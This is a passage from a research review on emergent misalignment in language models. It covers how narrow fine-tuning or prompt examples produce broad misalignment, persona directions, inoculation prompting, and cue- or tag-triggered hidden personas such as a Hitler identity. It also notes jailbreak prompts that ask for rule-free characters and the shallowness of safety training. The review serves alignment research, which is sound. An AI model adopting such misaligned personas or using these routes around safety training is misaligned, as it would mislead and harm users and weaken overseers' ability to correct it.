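Nadaf then removed this shared structure from the activations throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference. Adding the shared structure to the unmodified model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But removing it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior, so the experiment doesn't isolate what makes the behavior spread. He also used only one model, which had already been through post-training, so the subspace may not come from pretraining.

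Misalignment also depends on how fine-tuning changes the weights. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. With LoRA, 3.4% of its answers were misaligned, and at the lowest rank its activations moved toward the persona direction (cosine +0.17). With full fine-tuning, which can change all the weights, only 0.3% were misaligned and the activations moved the other way (cosine −0.10). But after full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the same model gave misaligned answers more than 20% of the time.

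The direction also isn't the same for every dataset. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct on different data and compared the resulting directions. The directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code averaged −0.04. Ablating the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but ablating the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%. The format of the data seems to account for part of this difference. Presenting the same content as code instead of advice roughly halved the misalignment that fine-tuning caused.

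*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) reports possible differences of this kind between fine-tuned models that describe themselves differently. The 2025 finding of a single direction came from models trained on similar kinds of bad advice and may hold mainly for such models.

Within that group, even the attention heads overlap. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on medical, financial and sports advice. They scored 368 heads by how far each one's output moved the original model toward the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models, whereas three random sets of five would almost never share even one. Replacing the outputs of each model's top five heads with those from the original model lowered misalignment from 38.9% to 22.9%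 for medicine, from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports.

A shared head can still do different things in different models, so Haseeb and Tahir swapped the three shared heads' outputs between models. The swapped-in outputs had 59% to 119% as much effect on a model's preference for misaligned answers as the model's own outputs. The heads are therefore partly interchangeable, though the test used only nine questions, and the answers it compared all came from the medical model.

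Some of the reported behavior may also depend on superficial features of the data. Wang and colleagues realigned a misaligned GPT-4o with 35 short training steps on secure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw something similar when they alternated between training on bad and good financial advice. About 40 good examples realigned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and further bad advice didn't misalign it again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, bad advice could misalign the model a second time. They also found that the onset of misalignment wasn't consistently accompanied by a sudden turn in the LoRA weights, which earlier work had linked to it.

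### The same effect from a prompt

*Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin, Andriianov et al., 2026) tested whether narrow examples in a prompt can misalign a model without training on them, using 11 models from the Gemini, Grok, Kimi and Qwen families. Each prompt contained 16 harmless questions with harmful answers, all about medicine, finance or extreme sports, and ended with a harmless question on another subject. Nine of the 11 models gave misaligned answers to the final question, at average rates from 0.5% for a Kimi model to 21.4% for Gemini 3 Pro. Without the examples, the models gave almost no misaligned answers.

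The highest rate, 24.2%, came from examples that contained common misconceptions, such as those about why matadors use red capes, but no harmful advice. Gemini 3 Pro gave some misaligned answers after only two such examples, and the rate rose as the researchers increased the number of examples to 32. Larger models had clearly higher rates than smaller models in the same family in five of nine comparisons and a clearly lower rate in one.

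Harmless falsehoods can misalign a model through fine-tuning as well. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. The more strongly the model had disbelieved the answers before training, the more misaligned it became. In mathematics, the misalignment rate rose from 4% with the mildest errors to over 60% with the worst. If prompting works the same way, misconceptions a model firmly rejects should misalign it more than ones it half believes. Afonin's group didn't measure belief, so this hasn't been tested.

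Afonin and colleagues think the prompted effect comes from a conflict between giving safe answers and continuing the pattern in the context, both of which training rewards. Of 264 sampled reasoning traces from misaligned answers, 67% used words such as "harm", "dangerous" or "reckless". In some traces, the model wrote that a warning would be right but would break the pattern. The researchers then repeated the experiment with misconceptions and added a short instruction to put either safety or the context first. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

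| Model | 16 examples of bad advice | 16 misconceptions | Misconceptions, safety first | Misconceptions, context first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.4 | 24.2 | 1.2 | 41.2 |
| Grok 4 | 6.4 | 7.7 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 0.0 | 3.4 | 0.0 | 15.1 |

The instruction to put safety first lowered the rate in all four models. The opposite instruction raised it in three, but not in Grok 4. These results fit the proposed conflict but are weak evidence about the mechanism, because a request for safety would probably reduce harmful answers whether the model had taken on a bad character or was merely completing a list of wrong answers.

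The traces suggest the second possibility, at least for some answers. All 16 examples were in a single message, formatted as a list of prompts and responses with the last response missing, which encourages the model to continue the list. A fine-tuned model answers without such a list in its prompt. The researchers didn't test prompts in which the bad answers appear as the assistant's earlier turns.

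Before this study, the evidence suggested that examples in a prompt didn't cause emergent misalignment. Betley's group had put up to 256 examples of insecure code in GPT-4o's prompt and seen none. Afonin's group also found none with 64 examples of insecure code in four Gemini and Qwen models, but three of those models did give misaligned answers after examples of bad advice. The earlier null result may therefore have more to do with code than with GPT-4o. Code also has a weaker effect than bad advice in fine-tuning. When Wang's group mixed correct and incorrect data, 25% bad health advice was enough to misalign GPT-4o slightly, whereas code took 75%.

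### Whether both forms use the same direction

No published study appears to have tested whether narrow examples in a prompt and narrow fine-tuning misalign a model through the same internal direction. Afonin and colleagues measured only the models' answers, and similar answers are weak evidence of shared machinery.

The closest evidence comes from prompts that explicitly describe a character. Wang and colleagues measured the toxic persona feature on 15,000 jailbreak prompts, which users write to get around a model's safety training. The feature was most active on prompts that tell the model to play a character without rules. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its activity scored 0.96 at separating these prompts from harmless ones and 0.93 at separating them from other jailbreaks. So the same feature responds to bad characters described in a prompt and controls misalignment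 from fine-tuning. The researchers don't report whether suppressing the feature stops the jailbreaks, so it could be detecting a description of a bad character without causing the model to act like one.

Nadaf's evidence has the opposite strength and weakness. He used prompts to define his subspace and showed that fine-tuning depends on it, but his prompts also described the speaker directly. A model that reads 16 bad answers has to infer what the speaker is like, if it represents a speaker at all.

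For ordinary personality traits, *Personality Vector* (2025) reports that the hidden states of a prompted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a fine-tuned copy had a cosine similarity above 0.90 in every layer. Whole states can be this similar because most of their content is unrelated to the trait, as in Duan and colleagues' comparison of sentiment prompts.

Two other studies found differences between prompting and fine-tuning, but neither compared them on equal terms. Li and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on insecure code behaved worst on questions whose activations, in the original model, were closest to those of the training data. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.75 across four models. It averaged −0.08 when they instead instructed the original models to be evil, and +0.43 when they put eight examples of evil answers in the prompt. They conclude that emergent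 misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of persona.

But their eight examples were evil answers to general questions, while they measured distance from the insecure code, so there was no reason to expect the prompted models to be worse near data that their prompts didn't contain. The averages also hide large differences between models. Under the evil instruction, the correlation ranged from −0.66 to +0.69. A fairer version would put the same bad advice in the prompt and the training set, and measure distance from that.

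*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) looks at whether a model internally represents a persona's false beliefs as true. Instructions could make a model adopt a persona completely, apparently without a matching change in these representations. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on a persona moved its representations of the persona's false beliefs only 0.05 toward those of true statements. Emergent misalignment moved the representations of a set of falsehoods associated with historical evil by 0.28, and the model defended 56% of those falsehoods. This suggests that emergent misalignment changes what a model represents as true more than role-play does, but the false statements differed between the two cases, and the measurements concern a representation of truth, not a misalignment direction.

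The missing experiment is fairly simple. A researcher could extract the misalignment direction from a model fine-tuned on bad financial advice, then ablate it in the original model with the same advice in the prompt. If misaligned answers became rarer, and ablating other directions of similar size had no such effect, misalignment from the prompt and from fine-tuning would both depend on that direction. The main obstacle is that the highest rates of misaligned answers in Afonin and colleagues' study come from Gemini and Grok, whose activations outsiders can't access. The open models they tested gave few misaligned answers, though the 15.1% from Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking under the context-first instruction might be enough for this experiment.

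### Training with the trait already in the prompt

Developers can also combine the two methods through inoculation prompting. They add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait to the fine-tuning examples, then leave that instruction out when the model is in use. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code with a system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation) that described the model as malicious. When tested without that prompt, the trained models rarely showed emergent misalignment. Wichers and colleagues studied the same method that year, and Dubiński and colleagues note that Anthropic has used it in training its production models.

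One explanation is that the prompt leaves training less to learn. With the usual loss $L = -\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the target token, the pressure on the score $z$ that the model gives that token is

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = 1 - p$$

If a line of insecure code has a probability of 0.1, the pressure is 0.9. If the malicious prompt has already raised the probability to 0.8, the pressure is only 0.2. Without the prompt, becoming generally malicious is an easy way for the model to make all the insecure answers more likely. The prompt already provides that gain, so the model mostly has the details of the code left to learn.

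Drake and Eberstadt found this kind of selective effect in Qwen2.5-32B. Inoculation lowered misaligned answers from 4.75% to zero, while the coherence of the model's code rose from 65% to 87%. They also describe work by Chen and colleagues, who prevented a model from acquiring a trait by adding the trait's persona vector to its activations during training. By contrast, when Drake and Eberstadt steered Qwen away from the persona direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 24% to about 50%. Training may have shifted the model further toward the persona to overcome the steering, and the extra shift remained once the steering stopped.

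Inoculation alone is weak evidence about whether a prompt and training share internal parts. The pressure in the formula depends only on the probability of the target, so a prompt that raised that probability through entirely separate attention heads would reduce the pressure just as much. Chen and colleagues' result is somewhat better evidence, because a vector inside the model can replace the prompt. The evidence would be stronger still if the malicious prompt itself produced that vector and stopped protecting the model once researchers ablated the vector.

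### Cues that bring the trait back

An inoculated model has still learned the trait, at least partly. Tan and colleagues could bring out the misalignment with a short system prompt calling the model evil, and to some extent with one saying only that it writes insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues found that innocent prompts can do this too. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a malicious system prompt, then tested it with system prompts that asked for honesty or truth-seeking. The model gave a substantial share of misaligned answers, whereas the original GPT-4.1 and a copy trained on secure code did not. The prompts therefore brought out misalignment that fine-tuning had stored. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment.

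Another experiment used training data in which harmless personal facts together identify the speaker as Hitler. A model fine-tuned without an inoculation prompt gave Hitler's name as its own 31% of the time when a question had the same format as those facts. Of ten models trained with an inoculation prompt about role-playing an unexpected character, seven gave the name at most 1% of the time when they had no system prompt. With the inoculation prompt back in place, the models gave it almost every time, and some also did when a prompt told them never to adopt unexpected characters. The models seem to respond partly to the prompt's form, not only to its meaning. These results may not be typical, because with a differently worded inoculation prompt, a much narrower range of prompts triggered the behavior.

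If inoculation works by leaving the model less to learn, it should work best when the prompt already makes the model give the target answers. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by prompting GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, then training it on its own answers, after some filtering, with the same prompt in place. With that prompt, the trained model gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when it was trained on another model's wrong answers. Similar prompts, and ones with the opposite meaning, no longer triggered any misalignment. The result supports the explanation, but the original prompt still triggered misalignment, and the benefit didn't appear in every model they tried.

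Other remedies leave similar gaps. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. A system prompt asking for answers as a Python string raised the rate to 25.0% for that model, and to 22.3% for one whose data was only 20% insecure code. Training on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code worked better, and only 0.41% of answers were misaligned with the coding prompt. Dubiński and colleagues also revised one of Betley's findings. A GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code for teaching looked aligned on the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions mentioned a class.

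### Default and local personas

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, try to explain why some trained behavior depends on a cue and some doesn't. They propose that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it plays without special instructions, and that this persona influences the local personas that prompts evoke. Training under a prompt close to the default would change this shared persona, so the behavior would spread to other prompts, while training under a more distant prompt would mainly change a local persona.

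To test this, they trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four behaviors, among them reward hacking and constant mentions of goblins. They used 15 different system prompts for each behavior, which made 120 fine-tuned models. They measured how narrow a behavior was by comparing its rate under the training prompt with its average rate under the others:

$$\text{narrowness} = \text{rate under training prompt} - \text{average rate under other prompts}$$

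Before any fine-tuning, they also measured how far each prompt moved the model's last-token state from its default. The greater the distance, the narrower the behavior turned out to be, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

A second experiment changed the distance directly. The researchers first used unrelated web text to train Qwen to respond under a "playful" prompt as it would by default. When they then trained sycophancy under that prompt, it spread much further, and its narrowness fell from 26.0 to 5.6 points. Narrowness fell less for goblins, from 61.9 to 51.3.

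This suggests a different explanation of inoculation. A prompt that describes the model as malicious is probably far from the default, so training under it would mostly change a local persona rather than the default one. The model would still learn the trait but show it only when cued, as Dubiński and colleagues found. A prompt can both weaken the pressure to learn a trait and tie what the model does learn to a context. Zhao and colleagues didn't study emergent misalignment, so applying their model to it is still conjecture.

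Zhao and colleagues also tested which tokens the two kinds of behavior depend on. They ran each fine-tuned model under its training prompt and replaced its activations in one layer with the original model's, either at the system prompt or at the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's reply. Narrow behavior depended more on the system prompt's tokens, and broad behavior more on the start-of-reply tokens, which are the same in every conversation. They suggest that the system prompt's tokens carry the local persona and the start-of-reply tokens the default one. If so, narrow trained-in behavior affects the answer partly through what the model computes at the prompt's tokens, as a prompted rule does.

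## Fitted models of how training and prompt evidence add up

Prompting and training both change how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, so researchers can study how the two effects combine without looking inside the model. One proposal is that they add up on the scale of log-odds, where 0 means even odds, −2 means a probability of about 12%, and −6 means about 0.25%. Training sets the starting value $b$, and each example in the prompt adds an amount of evidence $e$, so that after $N$ examples

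$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + eN$$

Suppose a model's log-odds of showing a behavior start at −2 and each example in the prompt adds 1. Two examples bring the model to even odds. If more training lowers the start to −6, reaching even odds takes six examples, or 12 if that training also halves how much each example adds. Lowering the start only increases the number of examples needed, whereas reducing what each example adds to zero would stop examples from having any effect.

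Different combinations of starting log-odds and evidence per example can reach even odds after the same number of examples. A model that starts at −6 and gains 0.5 per example gets there after 12 examples, as does one that starts at −12 and gains 1. Researchers therefore fit the whole curve, because its steepness distinguishes the two cases. The first takes eight examples to climb from 12% to 88%, and the second takes four.

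The same scale can also describe training. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* models the training of small transformers as a competition between strategies. Simpler strategies start with higher odds, and the training data adds evidence for whichever strategy predicts it best. The paper gives this evidence less weight than an ideal learner would, because networks use their data less efficiently.

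### The Bayesian scaling law

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a curve of this kind from the Bayesian account of in-context learning. If a prompt contains $n$ examples of one task, the average probability that the model gives to the next correct example is

$$p_n = w_n P^+ + (1 - w_n)\,P^-$$

Here $P^+$ is the probability of a correct example under the right task, and $P^-$ is its probability under the alternatives. The weight $w_n$ is the probability that the model gives to the right task after $n$ examples, and its log-odds are

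$$\log\frac{w_n}{1-w_n} = \log\frac{\rho^+}{\rho^-} + Kn\log\frac{P^+}{P^-}$$

where $\rho^+$ is the prior probability of the right task, $\rho^-$ is that of the alternatives, and $K$ lets an example count for more or less than one full update. The first term is the start, and $K\log(P^+/P^-)$ is the evidence per example. With $P^+ = 0.6$, $P^- = 0.2$ and $K = 1$, each example adds log 3, or about 1.1. From a start of −2, the probability of a correct example rises from 0.25 toward 0.6. If training lowered $P^+$ to 0.4, each example would add only 0.7, and the probability could never exceed 0.4. The law thus separates two effects of training, a change in which task the model expects and a change in what it knows about the task.

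Arora and colleagues tested the law on small transformers with GPT-2's architecture, trained from scratch on artificial text from five hidden Markov processes, which produce symbols according to hidden states that change at random. The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, which matches the fact that all five processes were equally common. When they fitted the law to the first 5% of each curve, it predicted the rest with an average error of 4.9% of the mean probability, compared with 6.2% for a power law and 8.1% for a logistic curve.

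They then fine-tuned the networks on text from only one process. Light fine-tuning mainly changed the prior, which shifted abruptly toward that process once training passed a threshold that was higher for larger networks. Heavier fine-tuning also damaged the networks' ability to model the other four processes, lowering the probabilities they gave to correct examples. The researchers report that this damage began after about the same amount of fine-tuning in networks of every size. Since the prior shifted later in larger networks, a much larger model might not have a stage where only the prior changes.

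Preference training, which rewarded the networks for preferring text from one process to text from the others, had wider effects. It changed the probabilities for all five processes and even lowered them for the favored one, a known side effect of rewarding only the difference in probability between preferred and rejected text. As this training went on, the Bayesian law and its rivals all fitted worse.

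The group also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Their fits suggest that tuning made unwanted behavior less likely at the start but left the model able to learn it from its prompt.

That reading depends on the Bayesian law being the right description, and a good fit can't establish that. Across seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models, the Bayesian law had an average error of 16.3%, while a plain logistic curve with no tasks or priors had an average error of 16.0%. Arora and colleagues therefore claim only that the models' behavior is compatible with a Bayesian interpretation.

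Evidence from other tests on whether models follow Bayes' rule is mixed. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) showed models the results of biased coin flips. The forecasts departed from Bayes' rule mainly because the models started with poor expectations, not because they misused the flips. But *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) cites evidence that language models react to the order of examples, give more weight to some positions in the prompt, and follow Bayes' rule only on average over many orderings. A formula that adds one fixed amount per example may therefore describe a single prompt badly even if it describes the average of many prompts well.

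*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports that instruction tuning makes models worse at adapting to new information in their prompts, though not at using examples to bring out general abilities. The paper suggests strong priors as a possible cause. The same decline could occur if each example counted as weaker evidence after tuning, and comparing accuracy before and after tuning can't distinguish the two explanations.

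### One curve for prompting and steering

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, extended the account to steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say a given statement, after up to 128 earlier questions with answers that matched a persona. The five personas included a narcissist and a moral nihilist. The steering vector was the difference between the model's average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. If $m$ is the strength of steering, their formula is

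$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = am + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Because of the exponent, each additional example adds less evidence than the one before, as earlier studies of long prompts had found. Offsetting a change in the starting point therefore takes more examples than in the simple case. The table reuses the earlier numbers and adds a column for $\alpha = 0.5$, where evidence grows with the square root of the number of examples.

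| Start | Evidence ($e$ or $\gamma$) | Examples for even odds, constant returns | Examples for even odds, $\alpha = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| −6 | 1 | 6 | 36 |
| −6 | 0.5 | 12 | 144 |

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to some steering strengths and used it to predict behavior at others. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities, and the predicted number of examples needed for even odds had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual number. The formula also worked beyond personas, on a task with exchanged sentiment labels. But the correlations are less impressive than they look, because the data are smooth S-shaped curves and the formula has four adjustable numbers for each persona.

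The formula described average behavior better than individual answers, and the pattern did not hold under very strong steering. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini.

Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change in the prior because it adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the prompt contains. This is a choice of description, since the constant would have the same effect if it were called extra evidence. Bigelow and colleagues didn't fine-tune any models, but fine-tuning sometimes works much like adding a constant vector, as Wang, Engels and colleagues found with Gemma 3 12B. In those cases, the formula implies that fine-tuning should mainly shift the starting log-odds, before the prompt adds any evidence.

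### Undoing a fine-tuned persona with examples

Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalization*, made fine-tuning part of the sum. They propose that

$$\text{log-odds of a persona} = \text{prior} + \Delta_{\text{fine-tuning}} + \Delta_{\text{prompt}}$$

Their examples were biographical questions and answers about Hitler, each harmless in itself. Llama 3.3 70B identified as Hitler half the time after about six examples and almost always after 15. Bigelow and colleagues' formula fitted the increase well. The model's answers to unrelated questions also became less aligned. Its average alignment score fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100 on five such questions, and from about 91 to 74 on a broader set of 38. This resembles emergent misalignment, except that the examples contained no bad behavior.

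The prior seems to vary with both the model and the persona. GPT-4.1 was harder to prompt into the Hitler persona than Llama was, but a single example made it answer as the killer from the first *Terminator* film 44% of the time. Llama did so only about 30% of the time with 32 examples.

Berczi and colleagues tested whether a prompt can reverse fine-tuning. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 of the Hitler facts, then prompted it with contrary examples in which an ordinary assistant answered similar questions. After two passes through the training data, the model identified as Hitler 71% of the time, and the contrary examples undid 68% of the loss in alignment. After five passes, it identified as Hitler 99% of the time, and the examples undid only 14% of the loss. The researchers conclude that the persona had "crystallised" and that examples could no longer shift it.

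The log-odds account allows a simpler explanation. The persona's probability is 71% in the lightly trained model and 99% in the heavily trained one, which correspond to log-odds of 0.9 and 4.6, so the same shift in log-odds has much less visible effect on the heavily trained model. If the loss in alignment is proportional to the persona's probability, undoing 68% of the loss would leave the lightly trained model at about 23%, or −1.2, and undoing 14% would leave the heavily trained model at about 85%, or 1.7. The contrary examples would then have lowered the log-odds by 2.1 in the lightly trained model and 2.9 in the heavily trained one. By this rough estimate, heavier training reduced the examples' effect on behavior without reducing their effect on the log-odds. The estimate depends heavily on the 99% figure, since 98% would correspond to log-odds of only 3.9.

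Some of their other results don't fit a simple sum. With four or eight contrary examples, the lightly trained models identified as Hitler more often, although the formula predicts they would do so less. Berczi and colleagues think the question-and-answer format resembled the training data and triggered what the models had learned from it before the content of the answers took effect. If so, the format is evidence for the persona, and the formula needs a separate term for it.

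Describing another model, which was trained to adopt the persona only when a question carried certain tags, took more than one set of log-odds. Contrary examples with the tags lowered how often it identified as Hitler from 60% to zero, but contrary examples without them raised it to 72%. The researchers suggest that the model keeps separate odds for tagged and untagged text. A prompt alone could create the same division. When Llama's prompt mixed tagged Hitler facts with untagged assistant answers, it adopted the persona mainly for tagged questions, and swapping the tags reversed this.

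Three other datasets, on German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, came from earlier work on the broad effects of fine-tuning. Yet putting up to 90 of their examples in the prompt produced essentially no change of persona. Berczi and colleagues suggest that these facts don't point to any single character familiar from pretraining. That explains why the prompts failed, but not why fine-tuning would succeed with the same facts. Fine-tuning might get more evidence from each example, for instance by repeating it, which would fit the proposed sum of training and prompt evidence, or it might create a new association, which the sum doesn't account for.

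The researchers plan to vary fine-tuning and prompt examples together and fit one formula to the results. Until someone does this, the claim that their effects add up rests on separate curves and a few reversals.

### Why adding up doesn't require shared parts

Even a perfect fit would leave the internal question open, because separate parts of a transformer can easily produce log-odds that add up. For a choice between answers A and B, the log-odds are the difference between two scores that the model computes from its final state $h$. If $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the directions that raise the two scores, and $c_i$ is the contribution of component $i$ to the residual stream, then, apart from a rescaling of the final state,

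$$\log\frac{p_A}{p_B} = (u_A - u_B)\cdot h = \sum_i (u_A - u_B)\cdot c_i$$

Suppose some attention heads attend to the examples in the prompt and contribute 4 in favor of A, while an MLP changed by fine-tuning contributes −6. The two effects add exactly, to −2, even though they share no component before the final sum. In Gao and Gao's study of arbitrary labels, for example, the examples in the prompt and the labels' trained-in meanings contributed similar amounts to the log-odds, but largely through different components.

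It might be more informative if the effects of training and prompting don't add up. If fine-tuning alone shifts the log-odds by 3 and a prompt alone shifts them by 4, the two together should shift them by 7 if they act through independent routes. A total shift of 5 could mean that both act on one component that is close to its limit. But a later layer could also limit the sum of two separate routes, so confirming a shared component would still require an ablation.

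Results from fine-tuning suggest that a persona's log-odds on one set of questions don't determine how often it will appear on others, because which layers were trained can also matter. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how often fine-tuned models show a persona on questions like those in training and on questions from other domains. It converts both rates to probits, a scale that, like log-odds, stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, and finds that they often lie along a straight line whose slope depends on which layers the training changed. When the researchers trained only three consecutive layers, the slope for unsafe personas was steeper if those layers were early in the network.

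### Looking for the odds inside the model

Several studies from 2026 look for an internal quantity that changes as the fitted curves predict. The clearest evidence comes from small transformers, where researchers can calculate the right odds. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained networks on sequences such as rolls of one of three biased dice. In the middle layers, the state after $t$ rolls was close to

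$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_k \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t}$$

where $\mu_t$ is the average state, $\theta_k$ is a task vector for die $k$, and $\nu_{s_t}$ represents the latest roll. The weights $\beta_{t,k}$ add up to one, and they closely followed the Bayesian probability of each die. When the researchers set these weights to arbitrary values, the network's predictions moved toward the matching mixture of dice, so the network was using them.

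This arrangement covered only familiar tasks. Networks trained on three common tasks and many rare ones could also handle new tasks, using a second set of directions nearly perpendicular to those for the common tasks. Suppressing the common-task directions removed at least 84% of what the networks gained from context on common tasks, but at most 13% on new tasks. Suppressing the second set removed at least 85% of the gain on new tasks and at most 4% on common ones. Even leaving fine-tuning aside, prompted behavior can therefore use two internal routes.

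Yan and colleagues then applied their method to the persona questions that Bigelow and colleagues had used. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the weight on the prompted persona rose with the number of examples and correlated at 0.92 with the log-odds of the model's answers. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because any two quantities that grow with the number of examples will be correlated. Yan and colleagues didn't change these weights in this model to test whether its answers would change too, and they describe their evidence from pretrained models as observational.

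Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, did intervene in a pretrained model, but studied its judgments of a text rather than its own persona. As Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read a story, they asked it after each sentence how happy, sad or frightening the story was. A linear readout of its activations, recorded without asking the question, predicted these ratings to within about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Steering the activations changed the ratings, but it also affected related emotions. For example, steering toward sadness raised anger. When they steered along the readout's direction in a single layer, later layers canceled the effect, so they had to steer seven layers at once. A quantity that researchers can read from one layer may therefore depend on computations in several.

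Two mechanisms can also produce a single S-shaped curve. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, fitted a version of the belief formula to Llama-3.1-8B as it read sequences of words that followed the connections of a hidden grid or ring. The model needed more context to learn the grid, which they take as a sign that it started with lower odds for the more complex structure. They argue that heads that only copy earlier transitions wouldn't show a preference for the simpler structure. But the grid has 24 connections and the ring has 16, so a copying mechanism would also need more context before all of the grid's connections had appeared.

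Their interventions provide better evidence. Adding the average difference between grid and ring activations to a ring prompt moved the model's preference 45% of the way to its preference under a grid prompt, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The same vector was much less effective at promoting particular connections that the prompt hadn't shown. The researchers conclude that the model combines a representation of the overall structure with copying from earlier text. Patching the last token's state in late layers transferred the preference almost completely, but by then the state may already contain the answer.

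Only one of these internal studies, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, compares prompting with fine-tuning. It created historical personas using instructions, fine-tuning, and biographical facts in the style of Berczi and colleagues. All three methods did little to change which statements Llama 3.3 70B represented as true. Prompting and ordinary persona fine-tuning look alike on this measure, though they could still produce the persona through different components.

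Other kinds of training produced similar behavior with different internal changes. The study also used Open Character Training, which combines preference training toward a written description of a character with fine-tuning on reflections the model writes in that role. Llama trained this way defended its persona's false beliefs 62% of the time when challenged, slightly more often than the emergently misaligned Llama defended a different set of falsehoods. But character training moved the model's representation of the false statements only 0.12 of the way from false to true, less than half as far as emergent misalignment did.

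## How far safety training reaches behavior picked up from the prompt

Whether safety training can constrain behavior a model picks up from its prompt depends partly on what the training changed. No prompt could restore an ability that training had removed from the weights, but most of the evidence suggests that safety training leaves harmful abilities in place and makes the model less likely to use them. Recent work, however, finds that it also reorganizes the weights behind those abilities.

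### A detour around toxic units

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT2-medium, a small early model that often continues rude prompts with insults. Each of its MLPs has 4,096 units. Unit $i$ has a key vector $k_i$, which determines when it fires, and a value vector $v_i$, which it then adds to the residual stream $x$:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

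The function $\sigma$ stays close to zero for negative inputs and grows with positive ones.

To find the units behind toxic language, the researchers trained a simple classifier to recognize toxic comments from the model's last layer, and it reached 94% accuracy. They then looked for value vectors that pointed in the classifier's direction and found several that promoted swear words or insults. Subtracting one of them from the last layer lowered the average toxicity of the model's answers to 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305, on a scale from 0 to 1.

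Lee and colleagues next applied direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training, using pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. Toxicity fell to 0.208, yet the toxic value vectors barely changed, and every part of the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original. The toxic units fired less because earlier layers now added an offset to the residual stream that moved it away from those units' keys.

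The offset came from many tiny changes. In this model, an inactive unit outputs a small negative number instead of zero. If that number is −0.1 and training shifts the unit's value vector by −0.02 along some direction, the shift adds 0.002 along that direction, and a thousand such shifts add 2.

When the researchers made seven of the toxic units respond more strongly to their inputs, toxicity rose back to 0.458. This rise is better evidence that the ability survived than the similarity of the weights is, because brief training changes most weights very little regardless of its effect on behavior. But the experiment tested only one trait, in GPT2-medium, which is tiny by current standards. The change DPO made was also more spread out than the wrappers that Jain and colleagues found after ordinary fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues suspect this is because DPO penalizes straying from the original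 model.

### The opening words of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured outputs instead of internal activity. They gave Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and the safety-trained chat versions of both models 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer already written. At every position in the answer, they compared the probabilities that the chat and base models gave to each possible next token $w$:

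$$D = \sum_w p_{\text{chat}}(w)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{chat}}(w)}{p_{\text{base}}(w)}$$

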